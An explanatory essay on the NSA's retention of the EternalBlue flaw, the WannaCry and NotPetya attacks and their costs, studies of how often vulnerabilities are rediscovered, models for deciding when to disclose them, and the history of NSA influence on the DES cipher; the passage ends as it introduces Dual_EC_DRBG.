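Windows computers share folders and printers through a background service that receives messages from other machines. The service has to start reading a message before it knows whether to trust the sender. A mistake in how it handled certain messages let a sender run code on the machine without a password. The user did not need to open an attachment, visit a website or even be in the room.

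A spy who had broken into one computer in a ministry could use this flaw to reach the others. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could use it to spread automatically. WannaCry, which appeared on Friday, May 12, combined a worm with ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Each infected machine looked for others with the same flaw. The Intercept (2017) connected the outbreak to EternalBlue the same day. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

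WannaCry could infect only machines that still had the flaw, and a firewall that blocked file-sharing messages from the internet would have kept it out of a network. WannaCry also contained a kill switch, and it stopped locking devices after a security researcher activated the switch on Friday evening.

NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released on June 27, lacked that weakness and had a second way to spread. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study by Federal Reserve economists, explains that NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to report their taxes. The attackers had planted a back door in the program. NotPetya reached foreign companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

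Once inside a network, NotPetya used EternalBlue to reach unpatched machines. It also used a tool already circulating among hackers to collect administrators' passwords from the memory of infected computers. These passwords let it log in to patched machines too, so a company that had patched nearly all its computers could still lose them through the few it had missed.

NotPetya was meant to destroy data, though it looked like ransomware. Its makers had not designed it to keep track of the codes that would unlock a victim's files, so paying the ransom was useless.

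### The damage from WannaCry

WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Reuters counted at least 150 countries. Estimates of the total cost are much less certain. The Loop, a political science blog, cites a risk-modeling firm's figure of $4 billion, while Bateman's *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance* (2020) uses $8 billion, from an article published eleven days after the outbreak.

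The auditors' findings on England's National Health Service (NHS) are more solid. The attack affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked staff out of their devices at 34 of the 80. The other 46 were not infected but still suffered disruption, often because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and gone back to pen and paper. The worm also infected 595 general practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

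NHS England identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated that the total was about 19,500. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had their appointments canceled. The NHS reported no cases of harm to patients and told the auditors that none of its organizations had paid the ransom. It never calculated what the disruption cost.

The auditors also found that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and were vulnerable because their owners had not installed the March patch. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts about the patch on March 17 and April 28, but it could not make trusts act on them and had no formal way to check whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had assessed the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed.

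### The damage from NotPetya

In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that both governments vaguely threatened to retaliate.

Crosignani and colleagues collected the losses of eight listed companies from their regulatory filings and from press reports.

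| Company | What happened | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Interrupted drug manufacturing, research and sales; could not fill some vaccine orders | $670 million |
| FedEx | Its European subsidiary TNT Express still had service delays six weeks later | $400 million |
| Maersk | Reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Disrupted its worldwide food deliveries | $180 million |
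| Reckitt Benckiser | Halted production, shipping and invoicing at several sites | $117 million |
| Nuance | Disrupted its dictation and transcription services for hospitals | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | Lost email at various sites for days | $43 million |
| WPP | Suffered less because its systems were not fully integrated | $15 million |

These losses add up to about $1.8 billion. The usual figure for the whole attack is $10 billion, which *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* describes as a White House estimate. In its public statement in February 2018, the White House said only that the damage was in the billions of dollars. Bateman takes the same figure of $10 billion from an insurance industry service that estimates losses.

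The $10 billion figure is hard to reconstruct from individual losses. *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* gives higher losses for some companies, including $870 million for Merck, and adds $384 million for the French construction company Saint-Gobain. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts Ukraine's losses at about $560 million at most. Even with the higher figure for each company, the named victims and Ukraine account for about $3 billion. The remaining $7 billion would have to come from hundreds of smaller victims, or from indirect effects.

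Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers of the eight companies lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times what the companies lost, with the worst losses among customers that had few other suppliers. The $10 billion figure looks about right if it includes customers' losses, but the full cost was much higher if it covers only direct victims.

Johansmeyer considers NotPetya overhyped. In The Loop's comparison of cyber catastrophes over 25 years, the average loss is $14.8 billion in 2023 dollars and NotPetya's is $11.9 billion, which would contradict the White House's claim that it was the most costly cyberattack in history. But the estimates for older worms may be no more reliable than the one for NotPetya, so the ranking deserves little confidence.

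Axios cites the security company ESET for the claim that Ukraine suffered 80 percent of the damage from NotPetya, while Johansmeyer says that most of it occurred elsewhere. Both could be right if ESET counted infected machines and Johansmeyer measured financial losses.

### What earlier disclosure would have changed

Microsoft had released the patch 59 days before WannaCry appeared and 105 days before NotPetya did. Defenders of the NSA conclude that the agency's secrecy mattered little, since the victims could have installed the patch and did not. One way to test this is to suppose that the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012 and that Microsoft had issued a patch that year.

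The infected Windows 7 machines in British hospitals would then have had about five years to receive the patch. Some would still have missed it, since the trusts did poorly in their security assessments. But over five years organizations replace some computers, reinstall others and occasionally catch up on old updates, so far fewer machines would have lacked a patch from 2012 than lacked one from March 2017. Patching also went quickly once people took the danger seriously, and by the Sunday evening after the attack, 44 percent of England's general practices had installed the necessary patches.

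Earlier disclosure would also have helped older machines. Microsoft supported Windows XP until April 2014, so after a warning in 2012 it would have patched XP as part of its regular support. Instead, it released a patch for XP on May 13, 2017, the day after WannaCry struck. About 5 percent of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran XP. Some of these were scanners that only the manufacturer could update, and NHS bodies told the auditors that manufacturers often gave poor support, so a patch in 2012 might not have reached them.

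Disclosure carries a risk, because attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was and write an exploit to use against people who have not yet installed it. This had happened with Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, after Microsoft had issued the relevant patch, and infected more than 9 million Windows computers. A patch in 2012 might have led to a similar worm that year, but its makers would have had to write their own exploit, whereas WannaCry's makers could start from one that the NSA had already built and tested.

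The NSA also had other exploits for the same Windows service. The March patch blocked at least one more of them, EternalRomance, which the Shadow Brokers published alongside EternalBlue. If the agency had disclosed only EternalBlue's flaw, the Shadow Brokers would still have had other exploits to publish. Disclosure would have protected the hospitals only if the NSA had revealed the flaws behind all of these exploits, and the agency would then have lost more intelligence.

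For WannaCry, the case for earlier disclosure is still strong. The worm spread only to machines with the flaw, so cutting the number of unpatched machines by 90 percent would have cut the number it could lock by at least that much. Without a flaw of this kind, its makers would have had to trick people into opening it, as with ordinary ransomware.

The case is much weaker for NotPetya, because it needed only one unpatched computer in a network, and sometimes not even that. If one computer in a hundred lacks the patch, a company with 1,000 computers almost certainly has at least one that NotPetya can enter. If five years of updates reduce the share to one in a thousand, the chance is still 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, assuming unpatched computers are randomly distributed. That improvement would have closed this route into about a third of such companies, but the tax software had already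 given the attackers another way in. Earlier disclosure would probably have slowed NotPetya and saved some victims, but Ukraine would still have suffered a destructive attack.

These benefits have to be weighed against the intelligence that the NSA collected with EternalBlue over more than five years. Former NSA employees described that intelligence as exceptional, but outsiders cannot judge its value. The agency also had an option between disclosing the flaw at once and keeping it until a theft forced disclosure. It could have used EternalBlue for two years and disclosed the flaw before support for XP ended, which would have preserved part of the intelligence and given users three years to patch. Daniel raised this option in one of his nine questions.

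The NSA had the least to lose from disclosing the flaw after the theft. Once the agency had reason to think that someone had copied EternalBlue, the flaw was no longer NOBUS and the exploit was likely to lose its value soon. The patch came 213 days after the Shadow Brokers first appeared and 65 days after they advertised the Windows tools. If the NSA had warned Microsoft in August 2016 and the patch had come out by November, hospitals would have had six months to install it before WannaCry instead of two. Whether the agency was slow to warn Microsoft depends on when it discovered that EternalBlue had been stolen, which it has never revealed.

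### The officials' defense and Microsoft's criticism

Two days after WannaCry struck, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published the company's response, *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). He accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility for its software and said customers had to install updates, which he acknowledged many find difficult. He also blamed governments for "stockpiling" vulnerabilities, and compared the theft of the NSA's tool to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. Microsoft wanted an international agreement, a "Digital Geneva Convention", that would require governments to report flaws to software makers instead of storing, selling or exploiting them.

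Administration officials replied the next day without confirming that the exploit was the NSA's. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, said the United States was more careful with vulnerabilities than probably any other country. That may be true, but other countries publish too little about their rules for anyone to check. The flaw had also been in use since before the White House took charge of the process.

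Rick Ledgett, deputy director of the NSA until April, gave the fullest defense in August. In *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession*, Ledgett (2017) argued that both attacks used flaws that the maker had already patched or software it had replaced, on networks that their owners had not updated. He said the attackers would have pursued their goals with other tools if these had not existed, and he attributed most of NotPetya's damage to stolen passwords rather than to any exploit. He wrote that disclosing all such flaws would amount to unilateral disarmament and would cost lives, because American forces and counterterrorism officers use these exploits every day. He added that other countries would keep theirs, and that allies might stop trusting the United States with sensitive sources.

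Ledgett's point about passwords is sound and fits what Crosignani and colleagues describe. His claim that the attackers would have switched tools is more convincing for Russian military intelligence, which had already compromised the tax software, than for the makers of WannaCry. Ledgett himself called their ransomware poorly executed, and they probably could not have found an equally powerful flaw on their own.

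He also treated WannaCry as a Windows XP problem. The British auditors, who published two months later, found that most of the infected NHS machines were not running XP. This matters because it is easier to blame a hospital for running software its maker has abandoned than for being two months late with a patch.

The larger difficulty with Ledgett's argument, as his title shows, is that it is aimed at people who want the government to disclose everything. emptywheel (2017) objected that he had invented these absolutist opponents. Microsoft's proposal came close to that position, but most critics in the United States wanted a stricter review. Ledgett's argument about disarmament does little to answer those who ask why the NSA kept this one flaw, in a product that the U.S. military used, for more than five years.

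Ledgett also rewrote Smith's comparison. In his version the software industry built the missile's warhead by writing flawed code, the customers built the motor by failing to patch, and the ransomware was the guidance system. He assigned no part to the NSA, although the agency wrote the exploit that carried the ransomware from one machine to the next. Elsewhere in the essay he did say that those who retain flaws must "adequately safeguard them", which the NSA had failed to do.

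James Lewis, a former US official and a cyber expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Reuters that the NSA should be embarrassed but that hobbling it would not make anyone safer. Ari Schwartz, who had handled these questions in the Obama White House, thought governments could no longer expect to keep vulnerabilities for very long. Senators from both parties proposed a bill to write the review process into law, but Congress did not pass it. The White House published its new charter for the process that November.

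### Who took the tools

No government appears to have publicly identified the Shadow Brokers, and the NSA has never confirmed how it lost control of EternalBlue. In September 2016, some officials feared another leaker like Snowden, while others suspected Russia had broken into the agency, according to a Reuters story in Fortune (2016). The first release coincided with Russia's hacking of American political organizations. That timing made Russia an obvious suspect, but it is not evidence of how anyone got the tools.

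Suspicion also fell on Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home a huge amount of secret material. *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?* (Schneier on Security, 2017) reasoned that Martin could not be the publisher, because the group kept posting while he was in prison. Someone might have stolen the files from him, or he might have handed them over. Schneier thought the contents pointed to someone with a different kind of access, but conceded that Martin was the simplest explanation. Martin later pleaded guilty to keeping classified information, and prosecutors did not publicly accuse him of supplying the group. The Washington Post had also reported a separate breach of the NSA's hacking tools, discovered in the summer of 2015.

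How the tools leaked affects how an agency should protect the exploits it keeps. If an insider copied a library of exploits, even flaws that the NSA had never used were at risk, and the remedy is to keep fewer of them and give fewer people access. If Russian hackers took the tools from a computer that the NSA had used in an operation, the risk came from using them. Either way, someone else had EternalBlue for an unknown time before Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The hacking group Buckeye was using related NSA tools in 2016, before the Shadow Brokers had published anything.

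## How often others find the same flaw

Aitel and Tait doubted that Russia and China hold the same zero-days as the United States, while Nye's proposal assumed that they do. For years neither side had much evidence, because researchers had touched on rediscovery only while studying other things (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017). Andy Ozment found in 2005 that Microsoft had credited more than one finder for just under 8 percent of the flaws in a set of its bulletins. In 2013, Matthew Finifter and colleagues found a rediscovery rate of 4.6 percent for Google's Chrome browser.

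Two larger studies appeared in 2017. Herr and colleagues, at Harvard, first estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws are rediscovered each year, but they have since lowered that figure. A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated about 5.7 percent, which RAND's own data show is too low for a newly found flaw.

### RAND's private collection

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a working collection of exploits, which outsiders rarely see. It came from a research group they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 but exclude another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

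Three analysts searched public records for signs that anyone else had found the same flaws. Evidence could be a security notice, a patch, or a mailing list message from a programmer who had taken the flaw for an ordinary bug. By March 2016, 83 of the 207 exploits relied on a publicly known flaw. BUSBY had published eight of these itself, and outsiders had found the other 75.

To estimate how long a flaw stays secret, Ablon and Bogart used the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and a clear status. Many of these were still secret, so they applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The average life was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted about 18 months or less, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

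The 5.7 percent figure comes from a separate calculation. Ablon and Bogart imagined an agency that checks its stock once a year and throws out every flaw that has become public. The median share it would throw out each year was 5.76 percent. If the agency checked every 90 days, the median was 0.87 percent.

No characteristic of a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last. Flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, survived about as long as flaws in closed products. Differences between operating systems and between types of programming mistake were not statistically significant either, though a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. On this evidence, an official can use little more than an average to answer one of Daniel's nine questions, how likely someone else is to find the flaw.

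Flaws that BUSBY bought from outsiders were less likely to stay secret. Seven of nine such exploits became public, after an average of 521 days. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but they add to the doubts about exempting some purchased flaws from the US review.

### Public bug records

Herr and colleagues used the databases where software projects record reported bugs. They collected 2,679 serious flaws in four products and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

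| Product | Period | Serious flaws | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from an October 2017 revision. The original, published in July, gave a range of 15 to 20 percent, which The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Within weeks, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had mistakenly trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database. Many of those reports came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice. They then checked the Chrome records by hand.

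They also retracted the original abstract's suggestion that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and colleagues had calculated this figure by applying their rediscovery rates to Healey's estimate of the NSA's stock. Herr and Schneier conceded that this was at best a thought experiment, because nobody outside the agencies knows what kinds of flaws they keep.

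Even the corrected rates are rough. A database normally records a second report only until the patch comes out, after which nobody gains anything by reporting the flaw. Criminals and spies don't report the flaws they find. The OpenSSL count omits Heartbleed, which a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found within days of each other, because OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher. These gaps make the rates too low. But Herr and colleagues counted Google's own testing software as a finder, and researchers who follow each other's work are not searching independently.

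### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the gap comes from who was looking and what they were looking for. People who report bugs for a reward often use fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes, and two people with similar fuzzers tend to find the same flaws. Developers who build exploits for governments are more likely to read the code by hand, and they want flaws that give reliable access. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programs, told Herr and colleagues that researchers rediscovered 16.9 percent of flaws in its most severe class and 28.1 percent in the next most severe. If the most valuable flaws are also harder to find, a collection of flaws made for spies should have a lower rediscovery rate.

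The rest of the gap comes from how RAND calculated its figure. If the risk were a constant 5.7 percent a year, flaws would last about 17 years on average, but RAND's average is 6.9 years, which implies a risk of about 13.5 percent a year. RAND's survival table is much closer to the higher rate. Outsiders had found 21 percent of the flaws used by the 127 exploits after one year and half after five. At 5.7 percent a year, they would have found only a quarter after five years.

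Ablon and Bogart calculated the two figures from different groups of flaws. For the average life, they used only flaws that outsiders had found or could still find in current software. For the yearly rate, they used the whole accumulated stock, including flaws in abandoned products and flaws whose status they could not determine. Most of that stock had already survived its first year, when the risk in this sample was highest. The 5.7 percent rate may therefore suit an agency's older holdings, but 21 percent in the first year is the better guide for a newly found flaw. Some exploits combined several flaws and counted as lost when outsiders found any one of them, so the risk to a single flaw may be somewhat lower.

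On this reading, the studies nearly agree. If the revised Harvard rate of 12.7 percent held every year, others would find 49 percent of flaws within five years, close to the 50 percent in RAND's table. The match is partly coincidence, since the Harvard data mostly cover the few months between a first report and a patch. But for fairly new flaws, a yearly risk of more than 10 percent is easier to justify than 5.7 percent.

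A later RAND study of flaws in a public catalog found average life spans of only about three years, even in the longest-lived types of software. That sample leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, so its average is probably too short. All of these data predate the AI systems that now find flaws in large numbers.

RAND's collection resembles an agency's holdings more closely than the Harvard data do, because people with government experience built it largely for government customers. Herr and colleagues accept that agencies do not keep a random sample of flaws. But they object that RAND's collection is small and that nobody can check it because it is secret. They also find its 90-day rediscovery rate of under 1 percent hard to believe. In their own data, the rate after three months was 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android.

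Neither study could measure how often a hostile intelligence service quietly finds a flaw that the NSA is keeping. Ablon and Bogart used public discoveries as a substitute, which they called a weak assumption. Rival services might overlap more than the public figures suggest, since they use similar methods, or less, since each stops looking once it has the few flaws it needs in a product. The Shadow Brokers leak provides a small check. Herr and colleagues report that someone else had found and used one of its five serious flaws (20 percent) before the leak, but nobody knows whether those five were typical of the NSA's stock.

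### A rule for keeping a flaw another year

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, an honest review would rarely vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stock. How rare is rare enough depends on what an attack would cost. A simple rule brings the two together. An agency should keep a flaw for another year only if

V > (r + l) × H

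V is the value of the intelligence the flaw will bring in that year, beyond what the agency could get by other means. The chance that an adversary finds the flaw that year is r, and the chance that an adversary gets the exploit through a leak or by capturing it in use is l. H is the harm an adversary would then do that disclosure today would have prevented. Adding r and l double-counts years in which both happen, but at realistic rates this changes the total by only a fraction of a percentage point.

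Researchers can measure only part of this. The 2017 studies give a rough estimate of r, but they mostly count people who published what they found. If a friendly researcher finds and reports the flaw, the agency loses its exploit and the hospitals get a patch. The harm in H occurs only if someone hostile finds the flaw, and it can follow quickly, since BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Only a handful of known cases are available for estimating l. Only the agency can estimate V, and it has an interest in a high number.

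Outsiders can estimate H from the number of machines that run the product and the cost of past attacks. H is smaller than the total damage because some owners would not have installed the patch. It also depends on how many similar flaws exist. If there are many, an attacker who loses one will soon find another, so disclosure prevents little damage. Ablon and Bogart note that their low rate of overlap could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. Chen, Han and colleagues cite more than 16,000 newly reported vulnerabilities in 2018 alone in *Disclose or Exploit?*, which suggests that flaws in general are plentiful. But very few of them would let a worm spread across the world's Windows networks without anyone clicking on anything, so H remains large for flaws like that.

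Suppose H is $500 million and l is 2 percent, both invented for illustration. If r is 5.7 percent, keeping the flaw for a year has an expected cost of 7.7 percent of $500 million, or $38.5 million. The expected cost rises to $85 million if r is 15 percent and $110 million if r is 20 percent. An agency that valued the intelligence at $60 million would keep the flaw at the lowest rate and disclose it at the other two.

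The choice of rate changes the cost by less than a factor of three, while H can differ between two flaws by a factor of a thousand. The lower estimate of WannaCry's cost is $4 billion. If earlier disclosure would have prevented half of that, keeping such a flaw costs $154 million a year even at a rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent. For a flaw in Windows, a review board would learn more from estimating the damage carefully than from refining the rediscovery rate.

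### From one flaw to fifty

The risk grows with time and with the number of flaws. If r stays the same every year, the chance that someone finds a given flaw within five years is 1 − (1 − r)⁵. The table also gives figures for a stock of 50 flaws, near the top of Healey's estimate for the United States.

| Yearly rate | Chance that others find one given flaw in five years | Flaws found in one year, out of 50 | Flaws found in five years, out of 50 | Chance that others find at least one of the 50 in a year |
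|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | 2.9 | 13 | 95% |
| 12.7% | 49% | 6.4 | 25 | 99.9% |
| 15% | 56% | 7.5 | 28 | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 10 | 34 | over 99.9% |

Even at the lowest rate, an agency with 50 flaws should expect others to find about three of them a year. The agency may be right that any one flaw will probably stay secret, but others will almost certainly find at least one of the 50. A board that reviews flaws one at a time can easily miss this overall risk.

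The last column assumes that finding one flaw does not make finding another more likely. In practice, researchers who read about a flaw rush to search the code around it. Ablon and Bogart identified 24 BUSBY exploits whose flaws lay very close to others that had become public, and by 2016 outsiders had found 13 of the 24. Such clustering produces more years with no losses and more years with several, though the expected number of losses stays the same. A patch for a neighboring flaw is therefore a good reason to review a retained flaw early.

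The assumption of independence fails for leaks, because one theft can expose many exploits at once. If each of 50 exploits had a separate 2 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the agency would have a 64 percent chance of losing at least one. If the exploits could only be stolen together, the chance of losing any would be just 2 percent, but the agency would lose all 50. The average loss is one exploit a year in both cases. The public is much worse off in the second, because software makers must fix dozens of flaws at once while attackers already have the tools.

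### Buckeye and Jian

An agency can lose a flaw without a leak and without anyone rediscovering it. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that researchers link to China, had been using a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA back door, since March 2016. That was five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared and about a year before they published the tool. Buckeye used it against targets in Hong Kong, Belgium and elsewhere, and installed it with its own exploit for one of the Windows flaws Microsoft patched in March 2017.

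Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar differed from the one that later leaked, and Symantec found no sign that the group had the rest of the NSA's collection. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and built its own version from the recording. Symantec could not rule out that the group had stolen the tool from a poorly secured server or received it from an insider.

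In February 2021 the Israeli security company Check Point described a similar case. Another Chinese group, APT31, had used an exploit, which Check Point named Jian, that gave an intruder already inside a Windows computer full control of it. Microsoft had patched the flaw in March 2017, after the American arms maker Lockheed Martin reported it, and people had assumed the exploit was APT31's own work. Check Point compared the code and concluded that Jian was a copy of an NSA exploit from 2013. APT31 had apparently built its copy in 2014 and used it from 2015, about two years before the original leaked.

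Both companies inferred the copying from dates and similarities in code, and neither saw it happen. The evidence for Jian is stronger, because the resemblance was close and the NSA's version was older. If the companies are right, China had working copies of American exploits while the NSA probably still considered the flaws NOBUS. A report from Lockheed Martin suggests that someone used Jian against an American target.

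Two cases are too few to estimate l. Outsiders could recognize the copies only because the originals later leaked, so they would have missed copies of any NSA tool that never leaked. The cases do suggest that l rises each time the agency uses an exploit.

### Models of when to disclose and when to attack

The rule above treats each year separately. Tristan Caulfield, Christos Ioannidis and David Pym argued in a 2017 paper on the economics of the VEP that the real decision is when to disclose. They combined Daniel's criteria in a model for finding the best time to disclose, and used it to interpret the EternalBlue case.

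The earlier example can illustrate the effect of timing. Suppose the intelligence is worth $80 million in the first year and loses a quarter of its value each year as targets change their equipment. It is then worth $60 million, $45 million and $34 million in the next three years. With a yearly cost of $38.5 million, the agency should use the flaw for three years and then disclose it. If r is 12.7 percent, the cost is $73.5 million and the agency should disclose after one year. If r is 15 percent, it should disclose at once.

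In 2014, Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev asked when a state that has an exploit should use it. In their model, persistence, P, is the chance that the exploit will still work in the next period if nobody uses it now, and stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if somebody does. If the exploit's future value is W, using it now gives up an expected (P − S) × W. Leaving aside any discount for the future, the state should attack when today's stakes are greater than that amount. If P is 0.94, S is 0.60 and W is 100, the stakes must exceed 34. If S is 0.90 instead, they need only exceed 4, so a very stealthy exploit is worth using even when the stakes are low.

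In Axelrod and Iliev's model, rediscovery lowers an exploit's persistence, the chance that it will still work later if it is not used now. A state that expects others to find its flaw soon therefore has a reason to use it quickly. Reformers hope a high rediscovery rate will encourage states to disclose flaws instead. The model leads to early use because it counts only the exploit's value to the attacker and leaves out the harm to the attacker's own citizens. An agency that thinks only about its operations would reason in the same way.

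Other models add a rival that faces the same choice. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) describes two games in which countries that discover vulnerabilities either share them with the makers or keep them for attack. In one game the countries can only stockpile vulnerabilities, and in the other they can also attack. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, at least one country in both games does better by preparing to attack than by securing its own systems, so an arrangement where all countries defend is unstable. The result held across different rates of rediscovery, amounts of harm from cybercrime, and levels of skill and aggressiveness among the countries.

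A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Country A has a flaw that would bring it intelligence worth 10. There is a 15 percent chance that country B finds the same flaw, and B could use it to do harm worth 100. If B discloses everything it finds, its discovery does not harm A, so A gains by keeping the flaw. If B keeps what it finds, A faces an expected loss of 15, which is more than the 10 it would gain, so it should disclose. One country then attacks while the other defends. If the possible harm is only 50, the expected loss is 7.5 and both countries keep their flaws. The countries don't both disclose in either case, because keeping a flaw is safer when the rival discloses.

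Criminals could change this, since they may find A's flaw whatever B does. If the expected harm from criminals alone were more than 10, both countries would be better off disclosing. Moore and colleagues found that their result held at the levels of cybercrime they tried, but they wrote seven years before the WannaCry attack.

These calculations also assume that whoever decides counts all of the harm. Friedman, Moore and Procaccia, in *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, a companion paper about the United States, warn that an agency with both missions may have a conflict of interest. If the NSA gets the intelligence worth 10 but is responsible for only a third of the expected loss of 15, it would see a net gain of 5 from keeping the flaw, even though the country as a whole would have a net loss of 5.

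## Weaknesses in encryption: DES, Dual_EC_DRBG and the 2026 discoveries

The flaws described so far were mistakes in particular programs, and each program's maker could fix them. An encryption standard is a public method for scrambling data, used by thousands of products. A weakness in the standard affects all of them, and no single company can fix it. The NSA advises the civilian body that sets American standards, so it can strengthen or weaken a standard before anyone uses it. In the 1970s it did both to the DES cipher.

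### DES: better tables and a shorter key

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government and business data. IBM offered one, and in 1977 the bureau adopted a revised version as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

NSA staff disagreed about whether to help. Thomas Johnson describes the argument in *American Cryptology during the Cold War*, an internal history that the NSA later partly declassified. A good public cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the NSA had recently learned that the Soviet Union was intercepting American government and defense industry telephone calls on a large scale, which was a reason to protect communications at home. The agency chose to help, and then tried to limit the damage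 to its own codebreaking.

DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. In each round it mixes half of the block with part of the secret key and passes the result through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, which replace every six bits with four. The cipher's strength depends on these tables, because everything else in it is simple arithmetic that an attacker could undo. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables' numbers, and some outside cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness.

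In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which finally explained the tables. The attacker gets the victim's device to encrypt two messages, a and b, that differ in a few chosen bits. DES mixes in the key k with an operation, written ⊕, that outputs 1 wherever two bits differ. The key then cancels out of the difference:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

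The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to the tables without knowing the key. Only the tables make the difference between the outputs uncertain. If a table turns a certain input difference into the same output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict how the difference will change over many rounds. When a pair of messages behaves as predicted, it reveals information about the key used in the last round.

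The DES tables keep these predictions unreliable. For any input difference, no output difference occurs more than a quarter of the time. The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found holds for two rounds about once in 234 tries, and it has to hold for six such pairs of rounds, which happens about once in 234⁶ tries, or roughly 2⁴⁷. The attacker would need the victim to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text chosen by the attacker. Biham and Shamir also found that putting the same eight tables in a different order could reduce the work to about 2³⁸ steps, so the designers had clearly chosen the order with care.

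Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, confirmed this in 1994 in the company's research journal. His team had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful method that worked against many other ciphers.

It is less clear how much of the hardening the NSA did. Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, said the agency had not dictated a single wire. His colleague Alan Konheim recalled sending the tables to Washington and getting different ones back. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, while Johnson wrote that the agency had worked closely with IBM to strengthen them. All of these accounts except Konheim's are consistent with the NSA advising and checking while IBM did the designing.

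The sources agree more closely about the key's length. The Senate committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. According to Johnson, the agency wanted to cut it from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key takes 1/256 as much work to find as a 64-bit key.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who had recently invented Diffie-Hellman key agreement, estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could test a trillion keys a second. At that speed, it would try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours and every 48-bit key in under five minutes. The government disputed their estimate. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours, and NIST withdrew the standard in 2005.

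The critics were therefore right about the key, though not about the tables. Johnson wrote that the NSA had wanted a cipher that resisted everything except brute force, which means trying every key. That fits the idea of NOBUS, because in the 1970s few others could have afforded a machine to do this. The agency has never disclosed when it built one or how much DES traffic it read. The advantage was also temporary, because computers became cheaper every year, yet banks went on using DES for decades.

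Secrecy about differential cryptanalysis also did harm. For about 16 years, designers outside IBM and the agencies could not test their ciphers against it. In 1987 Japanese researchers published a cipher called FEAL, and Biham and Shamir later used differential cryptanalysis to break it easily. Anyone who relied on FEAL would have been safer if IBM had published the method. DES users probably gained only a little from the secrecy, since their cipher already resisted the attack.

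### Dual_EC_DRBG: a generator with a possible master key

Encryption also needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict the number a device uses to make its key can make the same key. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods for generating random numbers. The NSA had written one of them, the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator (Dual_EC_DRBG).

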